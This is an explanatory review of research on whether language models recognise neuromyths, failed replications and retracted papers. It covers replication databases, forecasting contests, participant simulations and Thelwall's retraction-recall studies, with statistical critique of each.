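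The correcting instruction succeeded, but the study can't show whether it makes models better at spotting errors or just more inclined to object. Every practical request contained a false assumption, so a model that objected to all of them would have got a perfect score. The researchers did have 16 true statements about the brain, and the models wrongly rejected between 6% and 17% of them when asked about them directly. For the practical requests, however, the researchers reversed these statements to make them false.

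The number of myths is small too. The paper treats a model's 280 answers as independent, which gives confidence intervals of about 6 percentage points either side of each rate for practical requests. If a model nearly always gives the same reply to the same request, there are effectively only 20 observations, and the margin is closer to 21 points. The rise from direct questions to practical requests is more certain than the rates themselves because both use the same myths.

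### Why a published finding is a harder test

A model can reject most popular myths by relying on serious sources over casual ones. The claim that we use 10% of our brains appears in advertisements and self-help books, while psychology textbooks mention it mainly to deny it. Articles that debunk it also tend to repeat its usual wording and call it a "myth", which makes the correction easy to learn. A few items on the two lists are less clear-cut, such as the idea that classical music makes children cleverer, which grew out of a published experiment on college students.

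Serious sources disagree about ego depletion. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* notes that the main meta-analysis covered 198 experiments, all but 47 of which had statistically significant results. Wolff, Baumann and Englert (2018), in *Self-reports from behind the scenes*, found 1,721 researchers who had published on the subject. Social priming had similar standing. According to *tracking replications*, it seemed so convincing that the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman gave it a chapter in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, before several independent teams failed to replicate it. A model that relies on journals and Nobel laureates will do well on the 50 myths but badly on these findings. Asking it for scientific evidence might even make the answer worse, since it could list real papers that support the effect.

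In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong in an "AI scientist", a system that searches the literature and proposes research. Someone asks it for ways to improve self-control. It retrieves the early studies and reviews of ego depletion but misses the failed replications, then writes a confident proposal. A second model, acting as reviewer, approves the proposal because it is well supported by citations. Neither model has invented a paper or a finding. Chauhan later lists ego depletion among the problems that existing systems already show, but the paper reports no test of this example.

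Questions about myths also have simpler answers. "False" is enough for the 10% claim, but a correct answer on ego depletion has to treat brief and long tasks separately. A high score on myths is therefore weak evidence that a model handles failed replications well. The difference between direct questions and practical requests is more likely to appear with published findings too, because it depends on whether a model brings up what it has learned without being asked, whatever the subject. No one has measured this difference for published findings, and it could be larger or smaller than it is for myths.

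### The FORRT databases

To test models on failed replications in general, researchers need a list of them. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a community of researchers and volunteers, has built two. The FORRT Replication Database (FReD) includes statistics for each replication. Its successor, the FORRT Library of Reproduction and Replication Attempts (FLoRA), omits them, which FORRT says lets it cover any field and grow much faster. Readers can search FLoRA on a page called the Replication Atlas by entering a paper's title, author or identifier. The page shows every recorded attempt to repeat the study, along with its outcome and the passage that the outcome was taken from.

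FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* describes the atlas as more than 4,400 original findings paired with attempts to repeat them, but far fewer have a recorded attempt. In August 2026, FORRT's *Browse by replication outcome* listed 979 studies with successful replications, 770 with failed ones, 586 with mixed outcomes and 96 with no recorded outcome. The other 1,975 had no replication on record, which, according to FORRT's *Studies with no replication on record*, is not evidence that a finding failed.

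About a third of the studies with a recorded outcome failed to replicate, but that share is not an estimate of how much research fails to replicate overall. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, who help run the project, write in *Did you know this study was replicated?* that the database is neither comprehensive nor representative, partly because researchers don't choose studies to replicate at random. A program that includes a language model finds likely replications and extracts their outcomes. Two people then check each entry, and a project leader settles any disagreement.

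FORRT records each replication's outcome as the replication authors described it, and advises readers to treat it only as a starting point. For example, its atlas page for *Self-control as a limited resource*, a 1998 paper on ego depletion by Muraven, Tice and Baumeister, lists one replication, which failed. The page omits the large multi-laboratory studies of ego depletion, which used other tasks. Someone who marked models' answers from this page alone would miss most of the evidence on both sides.

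### How a proper audit could work

An audit could start with original findings from the atlas that have at least two replications, either all successful or all failed. It would have to draw from a list of original studies rather than from FLoRA's rows, because each row is a pair of reports and the same report can occur in several pairs, as FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* explains. The replications should have appeared well before the models' knowledge cutoffs. Specialists would then write a short answer key for each finding, based on all the evidence about it.

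Researchers need to pair each failed finding with a replicated one from the same field and period that was about equally well known. Otherwise, they can't tell a model that has learned which findings replicated from one that rejects psychology findings in general. Citations are a reasonable measure of how well known a finding is, and the *FLoRA Citation Impact Explorer* already links the database to citation counts. The matching should use only citations from before the first replication, since a failed replication may change how often people cite the original. It should also include obscure findings. News outlets covered the failed replications of ego depletion and power posing, so a model might answer well about them and still endorse hundreds of findings whose failures got no attention.

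The researchers would present every finding to the model both as a direct question and within a practical request. For power posing, a job applicant could ask how long to hold the pose to raise testosterone before an interview. Power posing could be paired with Elizabeth Loftus's research on false memories, for which Weinerova and colleagues found two successful replications in the atlas. An interviewer could ask how to question a witness without planting a false memory. The model should correct the applicant but help the interviewer. The neuromyth study included no request like the interviewer's, where the assumption is sound and objecting would be a mistake.

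For direct questions, the main results would be the share of replicated findings that the model endorses and the share of failed findings that it endorses. The difference between these shares would be zero both for a model that endorses everything and for one that doubts everything. The difference alone isn't enough, because a model that endorses 90% of replicated findings and 60% of failed ones has the same 30-point difference as one that endorses 40% and 10%, but misleads people about failed findings far more often. For practical requests, the researchers would count how often the model objects to assumptions based on each kind of finding.

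With 200 findings in each group, the margin of error on a difference between 90% and 60% would be about 8 percentage points. Asking each question several times would show how consistent a model is, but it can't replace testing more findings. The atlas has enough failed and successful studies for samples of this size, though perhaps not after matching and requiring two replications. The results would also apply only to findings that someone has tried to replicate. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026) say in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* that nobody knows whether the findings replicate for over 95% of psychological research.

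The researchers should run the whole test with web search off, then with it on, and finally with the relevant atlas record in the prompt. The final run would show whether a model still tells the job applicant how long to hold the pose even when the prompt lists the failed replications.

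## Whether models can judge a finding whose fate they have not read

A model can give a sensible answer about ego depletion by recalling the failed replications from its training text, or by working out from the original studies that the evidence was weak. Recall only works if somebody ran a replication and published it before the model's knowledge cutoff. A model that could judge evidence for itself could also warn people about the many findings that nobody has tried to replicate.

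Any test of a model's judgement has to use findings whose replication results the model cannot have read. The Center for Open Science has run a contest on such findings, the Predicting Replicability Challenge, in which automated systems estimated the probability that each claim would replicate.

### How to score a forecast

The contest used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

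Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a system gives three claims probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and only the first replicates, the squared errors are 0.04, 0.36 and 0.09, and the score is 0.163.

A system that answers 0.5 every time has a squared error of 0.25 on every claim, so 0.25 is the baseline for having no information. Knowing the overall replication rate hardly improves on it. If 55% of claims replicate, answering 0.55 every time gives an average squared error of 0.2475. Answering with random numbers between 0 and 1 is much worse, with an average of about 0.33.

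Squaring the errors penalizes overconfidence heavily. If a system gives 0.9 to a group of claims and 61% of them replicate, it scores 0.32 on that group. Answering 0.5 would have earned a better score, 0.25, even though the system was right that the claims were more likely than not to replicate. A good score therefore requires both discrimination (giving higher probabilities to the claims that replicate) and calibration (giving probabilities that match how often they do).

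### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could also read the papers. The table shows the results of the three rounds. The last column gives the difference in replication rate between claims in the top and bottom fifths of forecasts, ranked by predicted chance of replication.

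| Round | Claims | Claims that replicated | Teams | Teams that beat 0.25 | Gap, top fifth minus bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (autumn 2025) | 132 | 52% | 10 | 0 | 4 points |
| 2 (January 2026) | 130 | 55% | 15 | 15 | 45 points (78% against 33%) |
| 3 (spring 2026) | 41 | 46% | 15 | 8 | 32 points (61% against 29%) |

In round 1, the teams would have done better by answering 0.5 every time. The round 2 systems had clearly found something correlated with replication. These results slightly overstate the teams' performance, because each team could enter up to three sets of forecasts and only its best set counted.

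A gap of 45 points is less useful in practice than it sounds. A perfectly calibrated system that could sort the round 2 claims only into the top fifth, the bottom fifth and everything in between would have a Brier score of about 0.23. The Center for Open Science says automated forecasting needs to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research.

The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in the first round to 63% in the second. The median AUC, which is the probability that a claim that replicated gets a higher forecast than one that failed, rose from 0.53 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* gives an AUC of 0.76 for each of two groups of human forecasters in SCORE, the programme that found about half of claims replicate. That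 figure comes from only 37 replications, so the human lead over a typical round 2 system is uncertain. The best systems matched or beat earlier efforts on these claims, depending on the comparison.

The systems did worse in round 3 mainly because of poor calibration. They still separated strong claims from weak ones, but the claims they were most confident about replicated much less often than forecast. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to the higher replication rates of the first two rounds. This can explain only a little of the decline, because forecasts that are uniformly 8 percentage points too high, but otherwise well calibrated, add just 0.006 to the Brier score. The change in material probably mattered more. The claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE, while those in round 3 came from a separate project on health behaviour. With only 41 claims,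 luck may also have played a part.

### Methods and possible leaks

The organisers allowed any automated method, including language models, teams of AI agents and older kinds of machine learning. The rules on the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* page require teams to publish detailed descriptions of their methods at the end of the contest. No team appears to have done so by early December 2026, and the organisers do not appear to have published the fuller analysis they promised for the autumn. It is therefore unclear which teams used language models, or whether those teams did better than the others.

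Published outcomes are unlikely to have leaked into the first two rounds. Entries for round 2 closed on 7 January 2026, and SCORE released its results on 1 April. A model could still have read about another laboratory's attempt to replicate one of the claims, but that would have helped in round 1 as well, when the forecasts were nearly worthless. The risk is harder to assess for round 3, though five of its original 46 claims had no completed replication to score against, which suggests that the health project was still under way. The systems also did worse in that round, whereas a leak would have improved their forecasts.

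The contest is decent evidence that some automated systems can do more than recall a published verdict. It is much weaker evidence about chatbots, because the systems in the contest were built for the task, had the relevant statistics, and had to give a probability. Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told The New York Times (2026) after round 2 that AI was picking up some signal but "would have to get a lot more accurate to use on its own."

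### SCORE's own machine systems

SCORE had already paid three teams to build automated systems. The developers, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026) that the systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The systems' main task was to predict human experts' judgements of each claim, because SCORE had many of these and few replication outcomes. The systems matched the overall spread of the judgements modestly well, but did not acquire the experts' ability to tell good claims from bad ones.

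Training on outcomes did not solve the problem by itself. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated market of the kind one SCORE team built. Each artificial trader represents a study that somebody has already tried to replicate, and bets that similar papers will have the same outcome. The final price is the forecast. The traders learned from 402 past replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal.

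The researchers then ran the market on 30 claims with unpublished outcomes. It predicted that all 30 would replicate, and 17 did. Its forecasts ranged only from 0.61 to 0.76, averaging 0.67 for the claims that replicated and 0.66 for those that failed. Its Brier score works out to 0.249, almost exactly the score for answering 0.5 every time.

These systems are weak evidence about current language models, because the market tests took place in April 2023 and the traders worked from a list of features instead of reading the paper. The results do show that having several hundred outcomes does not guarantee that a method will work.

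### How much the p-value gives away

A system can do fairly well at this task without understanding the claim, because findings with very small p-values replicate more often. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimate that a psychology finding with p = 0.05 has a 22% chance of being significant again, in the same direction, in a replication of the same size. The chance reaches 80% only at about p = 0.00005.

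Their method uses only the test statistics of the original studies and a model of how journals select results. Across 70 studies in economics, psychology and social science, it had a Brier score of 0.216. Prediction markets, in which academics bet on the same replications, had almost the same score, 0.220, even though the academics could read the papers and draw on their knowledge of the subject. In psychology, the method and the markets both scored 0.243, barely better than guessing without any information.

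Reading the p-value is a legitimate way to judge evidence, but it can't reveal that a precise experiment was badly designed. People who hope that a model will spot a bad finding usually have something else in mind. The contest compared its teams with constant and random forecasts. Comparing them with a rule based on p-values alone would show whether they had learned anything more. This matters for chatbots because someone who asks whether willpower runs out does not supply a p-value, so the model would have to recall the original studies' statistics or look them up.

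### Forecasting experiments that have no results yet

The best evidence that current language models can anticipate unseen results comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the preregistered plans for studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and asked them to forecast the size of each effect without web access. Vivalt scored each model only on papers whose results came out after that model's cutoff, and excluded studies with earlier public findings. The models were also told to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none in the final sample but some among the excluded papers, so the check seems to work at least some of the time.

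GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model in the study, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, but many of the true effects were close to zero, which made small errors easier to achieve. Average squared error is a fairer measure. Astra's was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for forecasting zero every time and 0.035 for forecasting the average effect in the other papers. The model had therefore learned a good deal about which treatments work and how well.

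This is judgement without recall of the verdict, but failed replications call for a somewhat different kind. To judge ego depletion correctly, a model trained on hundreds of papers reporting that the effect is real has to conclude that those papers are misleading. Vivalt's study doesn't separate trials of ideas with a misleading literature from the rest, so a model could do well overall and still get those trials wrong.

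### Models that play the participants

Some researchers instead have the model act as a participant in the experiment. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (Saynova, Hansson and colleagues, 2025) used 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project that published its results in 2018. Nine had replicated and five had not. In one that replicated, participants said they were more willing to travel 20 minutes to another shop to save $20 on a cheap item than on an expensive one.

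GPT-4o and three small open models each answered the questions 1,000 times in every set-up. If the answers showed a significant effect in the original direction, the researchers counted this as a prediction that the study would replicate.

The researchers measured success with F1, which combines the share of studies predicted to replicate that did replicate with the share of replicable studies that the model identified. They highlight a score of 0.77 for Mistral 7B, one of the small models. But on the 11 studies for which that model gave usable answers, predicting that every study replicates would have scored 0.78, because F1 doesn't count correctly predicted failures. The model did slightly better on the number of correct predictions, with 8 of 11 right against 7 for always predicting success. Even this was one of the best results from 15 combinations of model and temperature (a setting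 that controls how random the output is).

At low temperatures, a model often gave nearly the same answer every time. Sometimes this made it impossible to calculate an effect, and the researchers counted those cases as predictions that the study would fail. A model could therefore get credit for identifying a bad study just because its answers barely varied. In other cases the lack of variation produced implausibly large effects, up to 21.6 standard deviations, while no effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies exceeded 2.

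A model that reproduces an effect in this way is only filling in a questionnaire, not endorsing the finding. The same model might show the effect in its answers and, when asked directly, correctly report that the finding failed to replicate.

The simulated result is also not evidence that the finding is true, since a simulation involves no new people and draws on what people have already written. If a model playing a tired participant gives up early on a puzzle, that may reflect real behaviour, a common belief about tiredness or the published papers on ego depletion. The models in this study could have been trained on both the original experiments and the 2018 replications.

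Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show that such simulations can go wrong even when the answers look realistic. They had three small models imitate 59,508 participants in an experiment on climate messages. The simulated answers were about as close to the real ones as those from simple regressions fitted to human data, but the errors in the messages' estimated effects were about twice as large. Among the real participants, belief in climate change was only weakly correlated with action (0.11). In the simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with one that spelled out a psychological theory linking beliefs to action. The simulated participants were more consistent than the real ones, which is a serious flaw in a test of whether a psychological theory predicts behaviour.

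Newer models may do better. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) found that GPT-5.2 came close to the human result in an experiment on how credibility labels affect trust in headlines, while a small Llama model greatly exaggerated the effect. They could tell which simulation to trust only because they already had the human data. They also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects across dozens of psychology experiments, but also tended to find significant effects where the original studies had found none, which makes it poor at detecting false findings.

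### Whether a field's text hides its errors

A system trained on a field's publications has some way to correct for publication bias, because a paper's numbers may show that the evidence is thin even when its prose is confident. Vu and Faridani's method uses only published original results, yet it forecasts which of them will fail to replicate about as well as expert markets do. Schimmack's analysis of ego depletion likewise found strong signs of selective reporting in the field's own test results. Publication bias is still a common worry about all these methods. The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, a new contest to forecast trials that are still running, warns that models trained on published literature inherit this bias.

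A language model's training data also includes statistics textbooks and criticism of other fields, so in principle it could learn to recognise weak evidence in one field from examples in another. Vivalt's results offer some support for this. If models repeated the inflated effects in the literature, their forecasts should be far too large. For the three newest models, a forecast one unit higher went with an actual result 0.86 to 0.90 units higher, so any exaggeration was mild. However, the literature on economics trials may be less distorted than that of social psychology.

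The Predicting Replicability Challenge can't settle the question, because its teams did not rely on text alone. They started with 300 replication outcomes from FORRT's database, and before round 2 they also received the outcomes of the 132 round 1 claims. Performance rose sharply in round 2. The systems may have improved by learning from SCORE's own outcomes, which would fit their weaker results on health research. But the improvement could also have come from changes in the teams, since seven of the 15 in round 2 were new and the others had had time to improve their methods.

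There is some independent evidence that a model can learn things from data that it did not learn from prose. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a model on individual responses from 210 past experiments. On studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than those of the same model without this training. The model was predicting how people respond, though, not which published findings would fail.

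Researchers could measure what replication outcomes add by training two copies of one model, giving only one the outcomes, and comparing their forecasts for the same new claims. Testing whether a model can judge findings from text alone would require one trained only on documents written before about 2014. Its training data would include scores of positive studies of ego depletion and the original paper on power posing, but none of the large replications that failed. If the model still rated those findings less likely to replicate than comparable ones that later held up, it could not have been relying on memorized replication results.

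## Whether models know from memory that a paper was retracted

A retraction should be easier for a model to handle than a failed replication, because it is a dated public fact that the model only has to remember. Mike Thelwall, a data scientist at the University of Sheffield, led the two main tests of whether models remember retractions when they can't search the web. In the first, a model never mentioned a retraction unasked. In the second, three models recognised fewer than one in five retractions when asked directly. The papers were all famous, which should have made the tests easier. But the models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and neither test fully distinguishes a model that never learned of a retraction from one that did but didn't mention it.

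### Rating retracted papers for quality

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, started from 56,705 articles that the Retraction Watch Database or the citation index Scopus listed as retracted or questionable. They ranked these mainly by how often news sites, Wikipedia and social media mentioned them, took the top 250, and kept the 217 that had a usable abstract. By Thelwall's later count, journals had retracted 173 of these. Most of the others had a correction, an expression of concern or serious public criticism.

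The researchers gave each title and abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, and asked it to rate the research on the scale used in Britain's national assessment of universities. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) explains that the scale runs from 1* (recognised nationally) through 3* (internationally excellent) to 4* (world-leading). The researchers made each request 30 times, producing 6,510 reports, because an average of many ratings is more reliable than a single one.

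None of the reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. A few mentioned errors, but not the ones that led to the retraction or correction. The average rating was between 3* and 4* for 73% of the articles. The knowledge cutoff explains very little of this, since only eight of the 217 articles were first seriously criticized after it.

The researchers searched the reports for mentions using seven words or parts of words, such as "retract", "error" and "problematic", so they could have missed a report that called a paper "withdrawn" or "discredited". They also read the reports on the 27 lowest-rated articles and found plausible criticisms that were unrelated to the retractions. For five of these articles, the model described the topic (hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, for example) as controversial, but not the article itself.

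The high ratings show less than they seem to about whether the model knew of the retractions. Thelwall and Kousha (2024), in *Journal Quality Factors from ChatGPT*, had the same model rate 130,000 ordinary articles, and even the lowest-rated of 32 psychology journals averaged 2.59. Thelwall and Yaghi found that the model rated most health and natural science more generously than human assessors did. A rating of about 3* is therefore not unusual. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) reports that a paper's year, its field and the country of its first author also affect its rating. The 2025 study had no comparison group of similar papers in good standing, so it can't show whether a retraction lowered a paper's rating slightly. The absence of any mention of a retraction in 6,510 reports is much better evidence.

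Two articles got into the sample by mistake with a retraction notice in place of the abstract. The model gave them average ratings of 1.01 and 1.13, almost the lowest possible. Some of the drop may have occurred because a retraction notice contains no research to assess. Still, the model seems to have used the information about the retraction when it was in the prompt.

In *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Khedkar quotes Thelwall as saying that the team did not ask about retraction directly "because that's not what a user would do". The team asked for a rating on a British assessment scale, which few users would do either. But people do ask chatbots whether a paper is any good, and a well-informed colleague asked the same question would mention the retraction first.

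### Asking whether the claims are true

The second part of the study is closer to ordinary use. The researchers took the main claim from each of 61 retracted papers and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether it was true. They left out papers that journals had retracted only for duplication or a breach of ethics. The simplest claim was that green coffee extract reduces obesity.

| GPT-4o mini's verdict on the claim | Answers | Share |
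|---|---|---|
| True or probably true | 267 | 43.8% |
| Supported by, or consistent with, research | 58 | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 79 | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 29 | 4.8% |
| Uncertain, or in need of more evidence | 38 | 6.2% |
| Not true or not established | 89 | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 43 | 7.0% |
| False | 7 | 1.1% |

The first three rows add up to 404 of the 610 answers, so 66% leaned positive. But "partly true" is hardly an endorsement, and without it the share falls to 53%. (The paper's text gives 9.5% for "partly true", which contradicts its table.) The boundaries between the rows are also approximate, because the two people who independently classified the answers agreed only moderately well. Thelwall then settled the disagreements.

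Some of the positive answers may be correct, since a retracted paper's claim can still be true. Thelwall and colleagues say that most of the 61 claims were too technical or too general for them to check. They identify one claim, "Acinonyx kurteni is the earliest known species of cheetah," as demonstrably false. The paper described the species from a single fossil, which turned out to be a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. GPT-4o mini still gave a positive answer about this claim in 2024.

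Its answers also varied from one attempt to the next. It called 12 of the claims true all ten times and 38 true at least once. For five of those 38, it also answered at least once that the claim was unproven or untrue, so two people asking the same question could have received conflicting answers.

The model was more careful about COVID-19. It expressed doubt or disagreement all ten times for only five claims, and three of those were about ivermectin, face masks or vaccination during the pandemic, even though only six of the 61 claims mentioned COVID-19. The researchers suggest that the model had either trained on a lot of text about these topics or acquired special safeguards for them. Neither would require it to have learned about the retractions. For example, a model trained on reports of the large ivermectin trials could doubt a retracted paper's claim about the drug without knowing of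 the paper.

The researchers did not test the model on claims from sound papers for comparison. If it would have accepted 66% of those too, the retractions made no difference to its answers. A higher rate, such as 90%, would mean that something about the retracted claims made the model less likely to accept them, though not necessarily the retractions.

### Asking about the retraction directly

For his 2026 study, Thelwall kept the 161 articles that journals had retracted before October 2023 and asked three models whether each had been retracted. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an internet connection. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

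Even when the models were right that a paper had been retracted, they often gave the wrong reason. They also frequently named the wrong journal and almost always gave the wrong volume number. For example, Gemma 3 correctly identified a paper on superconductivity as retracted but attributed the retraction to poor reproducibility and "data fabrication". The journal's official reasons were that the paper had misdescribed its materials, measurements and data processing, and that others had questioned the reliability of its electrical resistance data. Gemma 3 was right that the data were in doubt, but fabrication is a far more serious charge than any the journal made.

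Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 articles in good standing, from eight journals of the open-access publisher MDPI. Given only the title and abstract, the models made 28 false claims of retraction and gave 48,803 correct answers. Given the full text, they made 55 false claims and gave 48,977 correct answers. More than half of the replies to the titles and abstracts were missing or in the wrong format, so the true error rate could be somewhat different. Some of the false claims included elaborate details. For one mathematics article, a model invented an entire retraction notice, in which the editors of the wrong journal alleged plagiarism and mathematical errors.

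These accusations probably did not come from spotting real mistakes. When Thelwall asked the same models whether the MDPI articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, all three answered yes for most of them, and Gemma 3 did so for at least 97% in every journal. He checked some of these criticisms in 30 articles and found only two plausible. If the models had called articles retracted because of such supposed errors, they would have said so of most of the articles.

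The three models tended to recognise the same retractions. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected number of articles that all three called retracted would have been

161 × (29/161) × (25/161) × (19/161) ≈ 0.5.

The actual number was 14. All three models answered "not retracted" for 125 articles, compared with 98 expected by chance. So the correct answers were not random guesses, and Thelwall concludes that they came from the models' training text, much of which probably overlaps.

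That is the most likely explanation, but the agreement alone doesn't prove it, because the models could also have been responding to the same clues in the abstracts. An abstract that claims superconductivity near room temperature sounds like it might have been retracted, even to a reader who has never heard of the case. The low rate of false accusations doesn't rule this out, because most articles in the MDPI journals make no such surprising claims. A better comparison would use unretracted papers with equally surprising findings and as much press coverage.

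The agreement also means that consulting several models would help only a little. Between them, the three models recognised 36 of the 161 retractions (22%), not many more than GPT OSS recognised alone.

### Never learned, or learned and not used

Thelwall's test may underestimate how many retractions the models can recall. The prompt told them to answer "from its title and abstract", which a model could reasonably interpret as an instruction to ignore everything else. Many of the wrong answers fit this reading. A typical explanation was "The provided text does not indicate the article has been retracted", and Thelwall himself suggests that the model had only scanned the text when it answered this way. The prompt also asked the model to copy out the retraction notice, which makes sense only if the text contains one. A model that remembered a retraction but not the notice had little choice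 but to leave the space blank or make something up.

Some independent evidence suggests that this kind of wording matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave models the titles and abstracts of papers from 2021 and asked for the journal, the year and the first author's affiliation. In a pilot, when he asked GPT-4o mini to "report" these facts, it often left the answer blank or replied that the title and abstract did not contain them. It reliably answered when asked to "guess". Nobody appears to have tried the same change with retractions.

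However, that study's results also suggest a problem that a better prompt might not solve. GPT-4o mini named the right journal for only 33% of the most cited papers in the study, and Gemma 3 for 28%, even though those papers had a median of 784 citations and nearly every citation names the journal. For papers with no citations, each model named the right journal 2.7% of the time. If a model can't connect an abstract with the journal that published it, it may not be able to connect the abstract with a retraction either. News reports about a retraction often describe the scandal and the scientist without giving the paper's exact title, let alone its abstract, so a model could have learned the story well and still fail to recognise the paper.

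Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, devised a way to separate facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the fact, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the passage. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask a model where Oasis played their first gig, and also which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

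GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored at least 95% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning first reduced the failures to 11–12%. Gemma 3 27B, one of the models in Thelwall's retraction study, had not stored 23% of the facts. This suggests that small models often have not stored a fact, while most of a leading model's failures involve facts it has stored but does not recall.

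Retractions are probably harder to recall than these facts. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 85% of the facts it had stored from popular Wikipedia pages but only 63% of those from rarely visited ones, and few retractions are as widely known as the contents of a popular page. Some models may never have encountered a particular retraction. Gracia (2026) estimates in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. A model trained on other sources as well might still have learned of those retractions from the news.

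Gracia also tested whether models use such information, though with European Union laws instead of scientific papers. Five models saw the original and corrected versions of a passage side by side and had to choose the one that applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each version carried a date and a label showing which was the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time. They had lacked information about which version was valid, and they used it once they had it. The test was easy, though, because the models were asked directly which version applied, whereas a request to summarise a paper gives no hint that its validity is in question.

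GPT-4o mini mentioned no retractions in thousands of reports in the 2025 study, probably partly because it failed to use what it had learned. It was slightly better than Gemma 3 at naming journals, so it might recognise a similar share of retractions if asked. Gemma 3 recognised 16%, which would be about 25 of the 161 articles. This inference is indirect because no model took both tests. Asking GPT-4o mini directly about the same articles would make it stronger.

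Researchers could settle this by adapting Calderon's method. They would give a model the opening of a news story about a retraction, stopping just before the word "retracted", and see whether it completes the sentence correctly. Then they would ask whether the paper had been retracted, identifying it first by its authors, journal and year, and then by its abstract alone. Finally, they would ask for an ordinary summary of the paper. A model that completes the news story but fails with the abstract has learned of the retraction without connecting it to the paper's text. A model that answers the direct questions correctly but omits the retraction from the summary has the information but doesn't mention it unless asked. To rule out lucky guesses, the same tests should include famous papers that haven't been retracted.

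### How far to trust a "retracted" verdict

Thelwall's figures show that the models had learned something about which articles were retracted, since they were about 260 times as likely to call an article "retracted" if it had been retracted as if it was sound. But when a model calls a randomly chosen paper "retracted", it is more likely to be wrong than right.

Across the three models, there were 73 correct recognitions in 483 attempts, a hit rate of 15.1%. The false-alarm rate with titles and abstracts was 28 in 48,831, or 0.057%. Suppose that journals have retracted one paper in every thousand, and that a model judges a million papers. It would recognise about 151 of the 1,000 retracted papers and wrongly accuse about 573 of the 999,000 sound ones. The share of its "retracted" verdicts that are right would be

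151 / (151 + 573) ≈ 21%.

Sound papers outnumber retracted ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones. The share of accusations that are correct depends on how common retractions are. In the main biomedical sample of *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026), journals went on to retract 0.041% of the papers, and at that rate only about 10% of accusations would be correct. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) counts 1,657 retracted papers from 2024 in Scopus, alongside about 3.04 million others. At that rate, 0.055%, the share would be 13%, although journals have had little time to retract papers that recent. The annual retraction rate passed 0.2% in 2022, and at 0.2% about 35% of accusations would be correct.

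All of these figures may be too optimistic, since the hit rate was measured on retractions that got a lot of press coverage. Models would probably recognise a smaller share of obscure ones.

People seldom ask about papers picked at random, however. If a reader already has reason to think a paper has a one in ten chance of being retracted, the same hit and false-alarm rates make a "retracted" verdict right about 97% of the time. But the false-alarm rate is unlikely to stay so low for suspicious papers.

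Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references and asked which had been retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list included 50 retracted and 50 sound papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher on Retraction Watch's list. The rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly labeled almost 18% of Boldt's sound ones as retracted. Among his 100 papers, less than three-quarters of those they labeled as retracted actually were.

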